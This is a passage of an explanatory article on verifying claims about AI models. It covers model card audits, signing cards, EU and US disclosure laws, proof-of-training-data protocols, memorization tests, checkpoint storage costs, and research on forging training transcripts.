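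Six of the companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, scored zero on basic information about the model itself, which includes whether the developer names the models its own was derived from. Releasing the weights doesn't guarantee openness about their origin either. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release weights, but they scored 32 and 26 overall.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. This matters for every test score in a model card, because a model trained on the test questions may score well from memory.

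*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) ranks xAI among the best documented developers, with a score of about 80%. The Atlas uses language models to score documents against its own list of topics, which includes safety subjects such as hallucinations and child safety. The Stanford index also covers data, computing power and use of the product. An overall completeness score is therefore a poor guide for the clinic, which would do better to check for the few fields it needs.

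### How many claims an outsider can check

A complete model card can still consist of claims that nobody outside the company can check. Two audits from 2026 tried to measure how common this is.

Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers. It used a six-field rubric to judge whether an outsider could validate each claim using only the information released with it. Only 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and lack of access to what the test required.

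In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 Hugging Face cards and 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford project that tests language models. Mahule judged 38.1% of them well supported, 20.1% unsubstantiated and the rest in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

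Chaudhury asked whether somebody could repeat the check, while Mahule asked how well the claim was supported, so their results don't show that Hugging Face cards are nearly twice as trustworthy as the big developers' documents.

Suppose the company describes its drug test in detail, including the scoring rules and a table of errors, but keeps the test cases private because they come from real patients. The 94% figure would then be fairly well supported, but no outsider could reproduce it. The company might also state, without evidence, that the model has 30 billion weights, which anyone with the files could check by counting them.

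The samples also differ. HELM's reports come from an outside tester with a published method, so including them probably raises Mahule's figure above the figure for the cards alone. Chaudhury's sample is small, so even if the 61 claims had been drawn at random, the true share could plausibly be between 13% and 33%. Neither audit counted false claims, and a claim that nobody can check may still be true.

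### Checking a card step by step

The clinic doesn't have time to check everything in the company's card. A reasonable procedure has three steps:

1. Match the card to an exact version. Note the revision and hash of the downloaded files and look for them in the card. If the card gives only a name, compare the dates, the number of weights and the number of bits per weight.
2. Sort the claims. Some are testable with files and data that the checker can get. Others are documented, meaning that the developer points to evidence such as a training log or an auditor's report. The rest are bare assertions.
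3. Rerun one testable claim, preferably the one that matters most for the planned use.

For the second step, Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI policy and research, suggests asking what the developer claims, what it tested, and whether the test supports the claim. The company claims that its model catches dangerous drug combinations, but if it tested the model on neatly typed lists of drugs, the result may not hold for hurried notes full of abbreviations. Developers often leave readers to work out whether the test supports the claim. *EvalCards* (2025) reports that model releases can give benchmark names and scores without specifying what each benchmark is meant to measure.

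Hugging Face's documentation illustrates the procedure with part of a real card entry for Yi-34B, an older model from the Chinese company 01.AI. The entry gives a score of 64.59% on the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. The test is "25-shot", meaning the model sees 25 solved examples before each question. The entry lists the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of models, as the source of the score.

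The main weakness of the printed entry is that it gives a model name but no revision or hash, so the checker has to find the revision that was current when the leaderboard ran the test. The score can be tested because the weights and the questions are public. Someone other than the developer also documented it, which makes it more credible than a company's own figure.

The hard version of the test has 1,172 questions, so 64.59% means 757 correct answers. Anyone who runs the same weights with the same settings should get 757 or very close to it. A result of 61% would mean 42 fewer correct answers, more than rounding differences between computers could explain.

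Even then, the settings are a more likely explanation than fraud. *The Missing Metadata in Most Language-Model Claims*, by tairc, lists choices that can change a result, including the wording of the instructions, the number and format of the examples, the temperature (how much randomness the model uses), the token limit and the rules for retrying. A checker who tested a 4-bit copy should also expect a somewhat different score.

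The clinic can't repeat the company's drug test without the private cases, but it can write its own test. Suppose it tries 50 dangerous drug combinations and the model catches 44, or 88%. If the true rate were 94%, a result this poor would still happen by chance about 8% of the time, so the clinic has little reason to complain. If the model instead catches 176 of 200, the rate is still 88%, but a result this poor would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. Chance is then an unlikely explanation, but the cause could be the quantization or harder test cases rather than a false claim.

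*CertClaim* (2026), a paper on detecting services that secretly substitute another model, warns that such checks can wrongly accuse honest providers. It recommends publishing any accusation together with the terms of the claim, the significance level (the accepted risk of a false accusation) and the size of the audit.

The procedure fails at the first step for a model like Composer 2, because its users never have the files. The claim of "frontier-level coding intelligence" is also too vague to test. Outsiders can still compare documents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google, to judge how transparent and verifiable they are. The reviewers did not test the models. Such a comparison can show that a company has stopped reporting a score, but it can't confirm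 that a reported score is correct.

### What signing a card adds

If `README.md` is in the folder when the publisher signs the model, the manifest includes the hashes of both the card and the weights. The clinic then knows that the card belongs to these exact files, which completes the first step of the check.

Checking a card also means finding out who vouches for the text, because whoever wrote it may have had nothing to do with training the model. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking about 40 minutes for each. Those cards may well be accurate, but they are not the developers' own accounts.

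A signature also prevents silent edits. Suppose the company finds a mistake and changes 94% to 89%. Hugging Face keeps a history of changes, but few users read it, and the repository's owner can rewrite it. If the card is signed, the company has to sign the new text, and anyone who kept the first version can prove what the company claimed in it.

Developers often update cards, though, and even correcting a typo would invalidate the signature on the whole folder. It is more practical to sign the card as a separate statement that includes the model's root hash. They can then revise the card without re-signing the weights, and readers can still tell which model it describes.

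A signed model card, like any signed claim, may still be false or incomplete. Readers depend on the developer's honesty for most entries, although research systems such as Laminator, which Erfan and colleagues mention, use secure hardware to attest to some of them.

### What the law requires, and who gets to see it

The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, considers disclosure at each company's discretion less useful for accountability than standardized, regular disclosure. The European Union and some US states now legally require certain documents.

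The law firm Kennedys summarises three duties that Article 53 of the EU's AI Act places on developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models. Developers must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models. They must also give necessary information to downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own systems, and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

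A voluntary Code of Practice helps developers with the first two duties. Its standard form covers the model's architecture, design, training methods, data sources and energy consumption, according to The Decoder. Developers who sign the code commit to keeping this documentation up to date and must retain it for at least ten years, according to a legal note on Mondaq.

The *Model Documentation Form* marks who may see each item. Downstream providers should receive the items marked for them without having to ask. The AI Office and national authorities receive theirs only after the AI Office makes a request that states its legal basis and purpose. The form isn't meant for the public, so if the clinic only uses a finished model, it may have to rely on the published training summary.

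The code also generally exempts open-source models unless they pose systemic risks, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The laboratory at the start of the clinic's chain might therefore never fill in the form, although the duty to publish a training summary still applies to open models. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* gives 2026 as the start of enforcement for new models and 2027 for existing ones.

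California relies more on public documents. One law required developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data on their websites by 1 January 2026, according to a bill summary published by CalMatters. It covers systems released since 2022 and applies again whenever a developer makes a new or substantially modified system available to Californians. This is the most useful of the American rules for the clinic, because it concerns where a model came from and anyone can read the documentation.

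A second Californian law, SB 53, is mainly about safety. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state law specifically about frontier AI, the most advanced models. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they manage risks. In its findings, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may also become dangerous and require further legislation. For now, the volunteer and probably the company don't have to report anything under SB 53.

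New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. The clinic will learn something from these frameworks and reports about how a large developer handles danger, but very little about which data or base model the developer used.

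*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) identifies three common weaknesses in rules about training data. The required disclosures may not serve the stated goal, they may go unenforced, and they may not change what developers do or what the public understands. The first weakness would affect the clinic even if everyone obeyed the law, because a summary of the laboratory's training content could be accurate without showing whether the company removed the names from its clinical notes.

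### Why cards are still worth having

Warnings about how a model shouldn't be used are often the most useful parts of a card, and a reader can usually take them at face value because a developer has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. Mitchell and colleagues modelled the list of out-of-scope uses on the warning labels on food and toys, and gave the example "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens".

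Among the 100 most downloaded models in Liang and colleagues' study, 89% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer. They quote one for a medical model, which "should not be considered a clinical diagnostic tool". If the clinic found this sentence in the company's card, it would know to have a doctor review the model's output before it reached a patient, without needing a hash or a benchmark. A missing warning is much weaker evidence, since the developer may not have looked for the problem.

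Cards also give investigators a starting point. ModSleuth relies on documents like these, and if a card names a dataset, investigators can at least examine the dataset.

The strongest reason to want a model card is that people can hold the developer to it. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people harmed by a model could use the card to seek a remedy. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) warn in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that the records companies must now produce may be compared with what they tell investors, customers and the public. Pao and colleagues expect lawsuits and trouble with regulators where the two differ.

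This could also make cards worse, because a cautious legal department may prefer sentences too vague to be wrong. Ambiguous wording was already one of the main failures Chaudhury's audit found. But companies also have some commercial reason to write good documentation, because it may attract users. In the three weeks after Liang and colleagues added the 42 detailed cards, weekly downloads of those models rose moderately compared with 92 similar models.

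If the company signs the specific claim "We removed patients' names before training" and a name later turns up in the model's output, the hospitals can show exactly what the company promised. To defend itself, the company would need a record of the data that went into the training run.

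## Keeping a training transcript and checking it

An ordinary training log would not be enough. Developers keep logs to spot problems during a run, so a typical log tracks the loss (a measure of the model's prediction errors), the training speed and any machine failures. The company could edit the log afterwards. Even an unedited log couldn't settle a dispute with the hospitals over whether the notes contained patients' names, because the loss would look much the same either way.

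With a training transcript, a checker can repeat the run piece by piece, loading one checkpoint, training it on the data that came next, and seeing whether the result matches the following checkpoint. The record described in *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* (2022), a cleverhans blog post on an early version of the idea, also includes any source of randomness and the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that works out each change to the weights. Both are easy to forget, but without them a repeat of the training would drift away from the original.

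A log can be hard to edit without being a transcript. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger in which each entry records the step number, the documents used, some test results and a fingerprint of the weights. Each entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry would change every later hash. An auditor recomputes the hashes and looks for inconsistencies but does not repeat any training, so the ledger would pass even if the company had written false entries from the start.

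### From stolen models to proof of training data

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to settle disputes over who owns a model. A thief can copy the final weights but does not have the checkpoints that led to them. The owner therefore saves the weights at regular intervals during training, along with hashes of the data used in between, then encrypts this record for a trusted verifier and signs it. In a dispute, the verifier repeats some of the training.

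Repeating the whole training run would be expensive and wouldn't reproduce the same model, because graphics processors add tiny rounding differences at every step, and these build up. Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, twice with the same starting weights and data order. The second model was about 95% as far from the first as an unrelated model would be. When they restarted from the saved weights at every step, the error was only 0.1% of the distance between unrelated models. Software settings that reduce randomness cut the 95% to 57%, but slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. A verifier should therefore start from a saved checkpoint and repeat only a short stretch of training.

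To save money, the verifier repeats only the stretches of training with the largest weight changes in each epoch (a full pass through the data). Jia and colleagues expected a forger's shortcuts to show up as large jumps in the weights, but Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) later conceded that the check was not robust to cheating.

A thief might also train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random start. To catch this, Jia and colleagues test whether the starting weights look random. For ResNet-20, the test could distinguish trained weights from random ones after an average of seven training steps. A developer who openly starts from an existing model has to supply a proof for that model too, and for any models before it, back to a random start. The clinic's company fine-tuned the laboratory's model, so its proof would be incomplete unless the laboratory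 also had one.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, applied the idea to governments that want to enforce rules on large training runs. In this plan, AI chips occasionally record a hash of the weights in their memory, and the developer must later provide a transcript showing how those weights were trained. Shavit called the problem of checking this transcript "Proof-of-Training-Transcript". It is harder than settling ownership because a thief gains nothing from a forgery that costs more than honest training, while a company hiding a forbidden run might pay twice as much for one. The company also has the true transcript to work from.

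Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, narrowed the problem to the data and called it proof of training data. They call the developer the prover. A valid method must do two things with high probability:

- accept an honest transcript, in spite of the rounding differences between machines;
- reject any transcript that names a different dataset, however much computation the prover could feasibly spend on faking it.

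A method meets the second requirement only if the verifier can recognise made-up checkpoints and the prover cannot find another dataset that would lead to the same final weights. Choi and colleagues have no method that provably does all this, but their tests catch the attacks they know of. They accept that any practical test will almost certainly miss a difference of a few data points.

### Tying the run to one dataset

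Suppose the laboratory at the start of the clinic's chain wants to keep a transcript for its base model. Under Choi and colleagues' scheme, it does the following:

1. It fixes the training dataset and hashes every document in it.
2. It joins the hashes end to end, adds a random number, and hashes the result. This final hash is the seed, the value from which a random-number generator produces its whole sequence.
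3. It gives the seed to two public generators. One produces the starting weights, and the other shuffles the documents into their training order. The last documents in the shuffled order become the validation set, which the laboratory leaves out of training.
4. It trains on the rest in that order and saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, together with the settings and the optimizer's state.

As a formula, with H for the hash function, d₁ to dₙ for the documents, r for the random number and ∘ for joining end to end, the seed is:

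s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r )

The laboratory may choose r freely, so it can run several experiments on the same data. The data determine everything else, and anyone who has the documents, or just their hashes, can repeat the calculation.

Suppose the dataset included a collection of pirated books and the laboratory wants to claim that it didn't. If it deletes the books from the dataset it shows the verifier, the seed changes, and with it all 30 billion starting weights and the position of every remaining document. The saved checkpoints then no longer match the dataset. Deleting a single comma would have the same effect. The laboratory would need to find another dataset whose seed produces the old starting weights, and the only known method, guessing and checking, would take far too long. It could train a new model without the books, but its weights would differ from those of the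 published model.

That last step assumes that two runs with different random starts end with different weights. Choi and colleagues give an informal argument for this assumption. The neurons in a layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what the network does. A layer with only 10 neurons has 3,628,800 possible arrangements, and a large model has vastly more. Each arrangement is a different set of weights, so a random start is very unlikely to lead to one particular set. The argument fails for some very simple models, where every start leads to the same weights. Choi and colleagues leave a full proof to future work.

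Fixing the order also stops a developer who knows the current weights from crafting training examples, or rearranging existing ones, to push the model towards weights chosen in advance. The seed prevents this because the developer must choose all the data before knowing the order or the weights at any point in training. The seed can't prevent the laboratory from secretly training on the books in addition to the declared data.

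### The verifier's checks

The verifier receives the data, the settings and the checkpoints, and divides the run into segments, each covering the training between two checkpoints. Choi and colleagues propose these steps:

1. Check that the last checkpoint is the published model. If the laboratory signed the model, the hashes in the manifest make this quick.
2. Hash the data, recompute the seed, and use it to work out the training order and the validation set.
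3. Check that the starting weights match the seed, and reject the transcript if they don't.
4. Run cheap tests on every segment and make a list of suspicious ones.
5. Add some randomly chosen segments to the list.
6. Retrain every segment on the list and compare the results with the saved checkpoints.

The low-compute tests in step 4 check for four problems. The model may not have trained on the data in the stated order, or it may have skipped some of the data. The validation loss may jump suddenly, or the weights may have changed much more than in neighbouring segments. A large change in the weights can mean, for example, that the developer joined checkpoints from two different runs.

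The random segments in step 5 matter because a developer might tamper with every segment equally, in which case none would stand out from its neighbours.

In step 6 the retrained weights will never match the reported weights exactly, so the verifier needs a tolerance. Choi and colleagues divide the distance between the retrained and reported weights by the distance the weights moved during the segment, averaged over the two versions. If the weights moved 10 units and the two versions end up 0.2 units apart, the error is 2%. Retraining the same segment several times shows how much error to expect from the hardware alone. The verifier needs suitable hardware, but it doesn't have to reproduce the weights bit for bit.

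### Testing for memorization

Two of the cheap tests rely on a small side effect of training. For a while after training on a passage, a language model predicts it slightly better than similar passages it has never seen. Choi and colleagues measure this memorization with a simple formula, where d is the passage and W the checkpoint:

memorization(d, W) = mean validation loss at W − loss on d at W

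Suppose the mean validation loss at a checkpoint is 3.20 and the loss on one passage from the latest segment is 3.05, so the memorization is 0.15. The passage could just be easy, so the verifier also checks the previous checkpoint, before the model trained on it. If the losses there were 3.25 and 3.24, memorization was 0.01 and rose by 0.14 during the segment. Random passages from the rest of the dataset should show no such rise on average.

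To check the order, the verifier finds the median rise for passages from the whole dataset and counts how many passages from the segment are above it. If the developer lied about the order, about half should be above it. Suppose the verifier samples 100 passages from the segment and 65 are above the median. A count that high would happen by chance less than twice in a thousand, so the model very probably trained on this segment's data at this point.

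The other test puts an upper limit on how much of the segment the developer skipped. The verifier sets a low threshold, so that 10% of validation passages have a rise below it. The model hasn't trained on the validation passages or on any skipped ones, so about 10% of skipped passages should also fall below the threshold. Most passages that the model did train on should be above it.

Suppose 2% of the segment's passages fall below the threshold. If the developer skipped a fraction κ of the segment, the skipped passages that fall below the threshold make up 10% × κ of the segment. That can't be more than the 2% observed, so κ is at most 2% ÷ 10%, or 20%.

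The true figure may well be zero, because a few passages will fall below the threshold even after honest training. A high result therefore justifies retraining the segment, but not yet accusing anybody. The calculation also depends on the validation set resembling the training data, which is why the seed, rather than the developer, determines the validation passages.

### How much retraining is enough

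Retraining is the strongest check, but each segment costs as much to retrain as it did to train. Suppose a run has 100 equal segments, five of them are false, and the cheap tests have flagged nothing. The verifier retrains 10 segments at random, at a tenth of the cost of the original run. The chance that all five false segments are among the 90 left alone is:

90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × 87/97 × 86/96 ≈ 0.58

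So the verifier has about a 42% chance of catching at least one false segment. The verifier would have to retrain 45 segments to raise that to 95%. Retraining ten would give a 90% chance if 20 segments were false, but only a 10% chance if one was.

A 42% risk of being caught may still deter a company that would lose its licence. But random retraining alone is a poor way to find a small deception, and the scheme depends heavily on the tests that need little compute to find the right segments.

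*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system in which the developer does the spot checks during the run. The software records every weight update in a signed chain and replays about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, to check whether they follow the declared procedure. A developer who makes 100 false updates has a 63% chance of being caught, and one who makes 300 has a 95% chance.

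At every update, the software hashes a short mathematical summary of the weights instead of storing them all. Liu and Sharma designed the summary so that a developer can't evade it by changing only a few weights. On a model with 2 billion weights, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

That is a heavy burden for a large run, but it leaves the verifier with little work. In tests, the system also detected secretly added data, which the memorization test misses. The main weakness is that the checking software runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer cannot forge its behaviour, but a well-funded company has a strong incentive to try.

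### Results on GPT-2 and Pythia

Choi and colleagues tried their tests on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, just under one full pass through the data. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the 18,000-step run into 18 segments.

The memorization effect appeared as hoped: on average, the model had memorized each segment's data best at the checkpoint immediately after that segment, and the effect then faded. The pattern disappeared when the checkpoints were compared with a different random order of the same data. It still appeared when the model went through the data a second time.

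To test the checks, the researchers then cheated in two ways. First, they left out 5%, 50% or 95% of the data. The test for skipped data used only 1% of the passages, yet it consistently distinguished honest segments from those with data missing, even when only 5% had been left out. Second, they made fake checkpoints by blending two real ones. These had a smooth validation loss but failed the memorization test because no training had produced them.

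The new tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the training run. The verifier computes the loss on 1% of the data four times, twice on the segment's passages (at two checkpoints), once on validation passages and once on random training passages. Computing a loss takes about a third as much compute as training on the same passage, so the total is 4 × 1% ÷ 3, or about 1.3%. This excludes retraining, so a verifier who also retrained 10% of the run would use more than 11% of the run's compute in total.

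Choi and colleagues also needed models they hadn't trained themselves. They used Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI, which had published the exact order of the training data. They tested the versions with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, at checkpoints near the beginning, middle and end of each training run.

The effect was clearer in larger models. By the end of training, when the learning rate is low and each update changes the weights very little, it had almost disappeared in the smallest model but was still clear in the billion-weight one. The test for skipped data also worked better on larger models, giving a poor limit for the smallest Pythia model and a good one for the two larger ones. Even with 5,000 steps between the billion-weight model's checkpoints, the test put the limit on skipped data at about 5% for an honest run, so a developer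 can save checkpoints less often without making the test useless.

This is encouraging for larger models, but a model with a billion weights is a thousand times smaller than one with a trillion. All the models were language models, and Choi and colleagues warn that the tests may need changes for image models, which often train on the same data many times.

### Storing the checkpoints of a trillion-parameter run

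Jia and colleagues calculate the storage needed by dividing the number of training steps by the number of steps between checkpoints, then multiplying by the size of a checkpoint.

A trillion weights at 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes, but Shavit points out that a verifier also needs the optimizer's state to retrain a segment. The widely used Adam optimizer keeps two extra numbers for every weight, and training software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weight as well. At 32 bits each, these three numbers add 12 terabytes, so a full checkpoint takes up 14 terabytes.

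Suppose the run uses 20 trillion tokens in batches of 20 million, which makes a million steps. If the developer saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the 1,000 checkpoints take up 14,000 terabytes. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing them costs $280,000 a month. The training data would add only about 80 terabytes. The total is a real expense, but a small one for a company that can afford to train such a model.

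A checkpoint every 10,000 steps would cut the total to 1.4 petabytes. Each segment would then be ten times as long, so retraining it would take ten times as much compute and rounding differences would have longer to build up. Saving only the weights at the original 1,000 checkpoints would take 2 petabytes. The memorization tests would still work, but nobody could retrain a segment accurately.

The developer can delete most of the checkpoints earlier if the verifier chooses segments during the run. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for verifying training in scientific research, records a single hash covering all the checkpoints from one epoch. A random draw then selects segments for checking, and the system keeps only those. The hash has to come before the draw, because a developer who knew the selection in advance could train honestly only in those segments. *SciCheck* never has to store more than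 one epoch in full. Large language models often see most of their data only once, though, so one epoch may be nearly the whole run, and their developers would have to make the draw more than once per epoch.

### Reinforcement learning and confidential data

The seed works only if the developer has all the data before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers during training, and a program or another model scores them. These answers become training data, so the developer cannot hash them in advance. Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to this kind of training, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) repeats the limitation.

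This is a serious gap, because developers now rely on reinforcement learning for much of what their models can do. The identifier that exposed Composer 2's base model contained "rl", the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning. A developer can still save the generated answers and the checkpoints, and a verifier can retrain segments from them, but the verifier can't be sure that no other dataset would fit. If new data arrives in large batches, the developer can compute a new seed for each batch before training on it, but reinforcement learning usually produces data too continuously for this to work.

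Fine-tuning has a milder version of the problem. The clinic's company started from the laboratory's weights, which no seed could have produced, but the verifier can compare them with the laboratory's published hash. The seed can still set the order of the clinical notes. If the company had derived its seed from the cleaned notes, it could show the hospitals that it had trained on those notes in that order. Showing that it hadn't also used the original notes would be much harder.

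The company would also have to let somebody see the notes. Jia and colleagues suggest publishing hashes of the data and revealing the data itself only for the segments the verifier picks. If the company trained on the notes three times, in a new order each time, and the verifier repeated 10% of each pass, the verifier would see about 27% of the notes. The hospitals may refuse to allow even that.

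Shavit proposes a computer cluster that both sides trust and that is cut off from the outside world. The developer first gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript. Later, the developer loads the files onto the cluster, where software confirms they match the hashes, runs the checks and reports whether the transcript passed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which a data centre's operator sends the transcript to a mutually trusted data centre that repeats part of the run. Such a cluster needs hardware similar to the developer's, which may be hard to get if the developer uses its own chips. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead retrain a chosen segment itself, saving checkpoints closer together until the pieces are small enough for the verifier to check. Zero-knowledge proofs could in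 principle avoid revealing the data at all.

### Who publishes a transcript

Developers of fully open models publish much of a transcript voluntarily, mainly so that other researchers can study and build on their work.

*SwaFlow* (2026), a set of experimental language models released in November, comes closest to a complete training transcript. Its developers published 386 training states, the order of the data, the code and the configuration of every run. Anybody can resume training from any of these states and regenerate the data behind any step. The developers saved a state every 20 billion tokens, but the published ones are mostly 40 billion tokens apart, so an outsider checking a run has to retrain longer segments than the developers would.

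Olmo 3 is a more widely known example. The American research institute Ai2 released it in November 2025 in sizes of 7 and 32 billion weights. Wolfe writes in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* that the release includes checkpoints from the whole training process, all the training data and the full code, so that others could retrain the models from scratch. According to InfoQ (2025), Ai2 says it released all this because a finished model is only a snapshot of a complex process, and people who want to modify or improve the model need the rest.

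Other projects leave wider gaps between checkpoints. The chipmaker AMD's *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 16 billion weights. AMD released a checkpoint from every major stage of its training, along with the data mixtures, settings and code. The Swiss project *Apertus 1.5* (2026) released its full training code, exact versions of its datasets and major intermediate checkpoints. If a long stage has checkpoints only at its beginning and end, a verifier has to repeat the whole stage, and rounding differences may make the result useless. Releases like these are therefore more useful for examining what went into a model than for proving it.

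Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01*, released all the intermediate checkpoints, logs and training code for small models of up to 1.7 billion weights. The models are useful for testing new verification methods because they were trained on eight well-known datasets.

A model may also be called "fully open" before all its files are released. In September 2026 the Institute of Foundation Models at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, launched K2 Horizon, a family of six models with up to 375 billion weights. Middle East AI News reported that the entire family came with its code, training data and methods. The model card MBZUAI-IFM's *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF* lists intermediate checkpoints as released. But the largest model's card, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, says that only the final checkpoint has been released, and that the intermediate checkpoints, data and code "will be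 released". Until they are, outsiders can't check a training transcript for the largest model.

Publishing the data order also proves less than committing to it. Outsiders can retrain segments of an open run and confirm that the data leads from one checkpoint to the next. To rule out a convenient choice of order or starting weights, they also need to know that the developer derived both from hashes of the data. Open projects could easily add this, since they already fix their seeds and publish their datasets.

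No frontier laboratory is publicly known to have shown an outside verifier a full transcript of a leading model. The South Korean competition came closer than most, because outside specialists reviewed the teams' training logs, but reviewing logs is a much weaker check than retraining segments. Leading companies treat their data and methods as trade secrets, and rivals could learn a lot from a transcript.

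As a much smaller first step, responsible companies could publish hashes of the transcripts of their large training runs, as Shavit suggested in 2023. The hashes would reveal almost nothing to competitors and would cost very little to make. If a regulator or court later demanded a transcript, the company could not substitute a newly written one without detection.

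## What a transcript that passes its checks can still hide

Publishing a hash stops a company from rewriting its transcript later, but the transcript may already have been false when the company hashed it. The main difficulty is that more than one dataset can account for the same final weights. In the crudest case, which Choi and colleagues mention, a developer claims that training began at the finished model and ran for zero steps, a claim that fits any dataset. A check on the starting weights exposes this, but subtler versions are harder to rule out, and researchers disagree about how much they matter.

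### Two batches, one update

Training programs process data in batches. For each batch, the program calculates how every example would change the weights, then applies the average change. Different sets of examples can produce the same average, just as 2, 4 and 9 have the same average as 3, 5 and 7. A developer who wants to deny having used a certain record could therefore look for a batch without it that would have changed the weights in almost the same way, and write that batch into the transcript, which researchers call data forging. The checkpoints stay the same, and a verifier who retrains from the false transcript gets nearly matching ones.

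*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) raised the problem for unlearning, which means removing a record's influence from a trained model. European law gives people a right to have their data erased. Suppose a patient asks the company that fine-tuned the clinic's model to make it forget her notes. Retraining without them is expensive, so the company might leave the model alone and edit the transcript instead. The same weights would then count as trained both with and without her notes.

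Thudi and colleagues proved that for any tolerance above zero, some datasets can be forged from entirely different data. In their proof, the forger can choose the batch size and collect as much new data as they like. In experiments on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the forged updates produced weights within 10⁻⁴ of the true ones, and within about 10⁻⁶ with large batches. Thudi and colleagues concluded that neither the final weights nor the full series of checkpoints can prove that a record was absent from the training data. A company can only prove that it followed a procedure designed for outside scrutiny.

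Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, studied a forger with much less to work with, a thief who has only the final weights and must invent the whole training history. Their false histories passed under a range of verification settings and took a fraction of the computation that earlier attacks needed. One earlier attack had needed a lax verifier, who retrained 100 steps at a time and accepted results up to 10% off. It failed when Fang and colleagues reduced these figures to 10 steps and 1%.

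They also explained why nobody can yet prove the method secure. To set the best tolerance, a verifier would need a precise model of how rounding noise affects training, and none exists. To show that a thief can't fabricate a training history with little computation, someone would have to settle whether the final weights determine a single training path. This is an open problem in learning theory, but it has not yet led to a practical attack.

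### How much error to allow

Whether forging works in practice depends on how closely the retrained weights must match the recorded ones. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the errors of honest reruns and compared them with the errors of forgeries. For a small digit-recognition network, the honest errors were:

| How the verifier repeated a training step | Largest difference from the recorded weights |
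|---|---|
| Same type of GPU, fixed order of calculations | 0 |
| Same type of GPU, normal settings | about 10⁻⁸ |
| Different type of GPU, normal settings | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Different type of GPU, fixed order of calculations | about 10⁻⁶ |
| Low-precision 16-bit arithmetic (bfloat16) | about 7 × 10⁻⁵ |

Forgeries that replaced every example in a batch were easy to spot. Their errors were at least 10,000 times as large as honest ones in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and about 100 times as large in bfloat16. Replacing only one example in a large batch is harder to spot because the others stay the same. When one example in 100 was replaced and the arithmetic was in bfloat16, the forgery's error was sometimes no larger than an honest one.

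But the forger can't count on this. Records that the model already predicts well are easy to replace because they barely change the weights, but early in training the model predicts few records well. The patient's notes come up once in every pass through the data, and the forger has to replace them convincingly each time. Suliman and colleagues concluded that a verifier who first measures the honest error will catch the existing forgeries.

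They also report that Baluta and colleagues take a stricter position, that the verifier should accept no error at all, because a computer with the same software, hardware and random seeds should repeat a calculation exactly. The first row of the table supports this. But the verifier may not have the developer's hardware. A verifier who tests only on their own GPUs and sets the tolerance at 10⁻⁸ would reject an honest developer who used another type of GPU.

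Raising the tolerance to 10⁻⁶ solves that problem but allows a forger 100 times as much error. Thudi and colleagues achieved an error of about that size on the same kind of network. The two teams used different batch sizes, so the comparison is rough, but it helps explain how they reached opposite conclusions. Thudi and colleagues assumed only that the tolerance was above zero, while Suliman and colleagues assumed that it would be no larger than the honest error.

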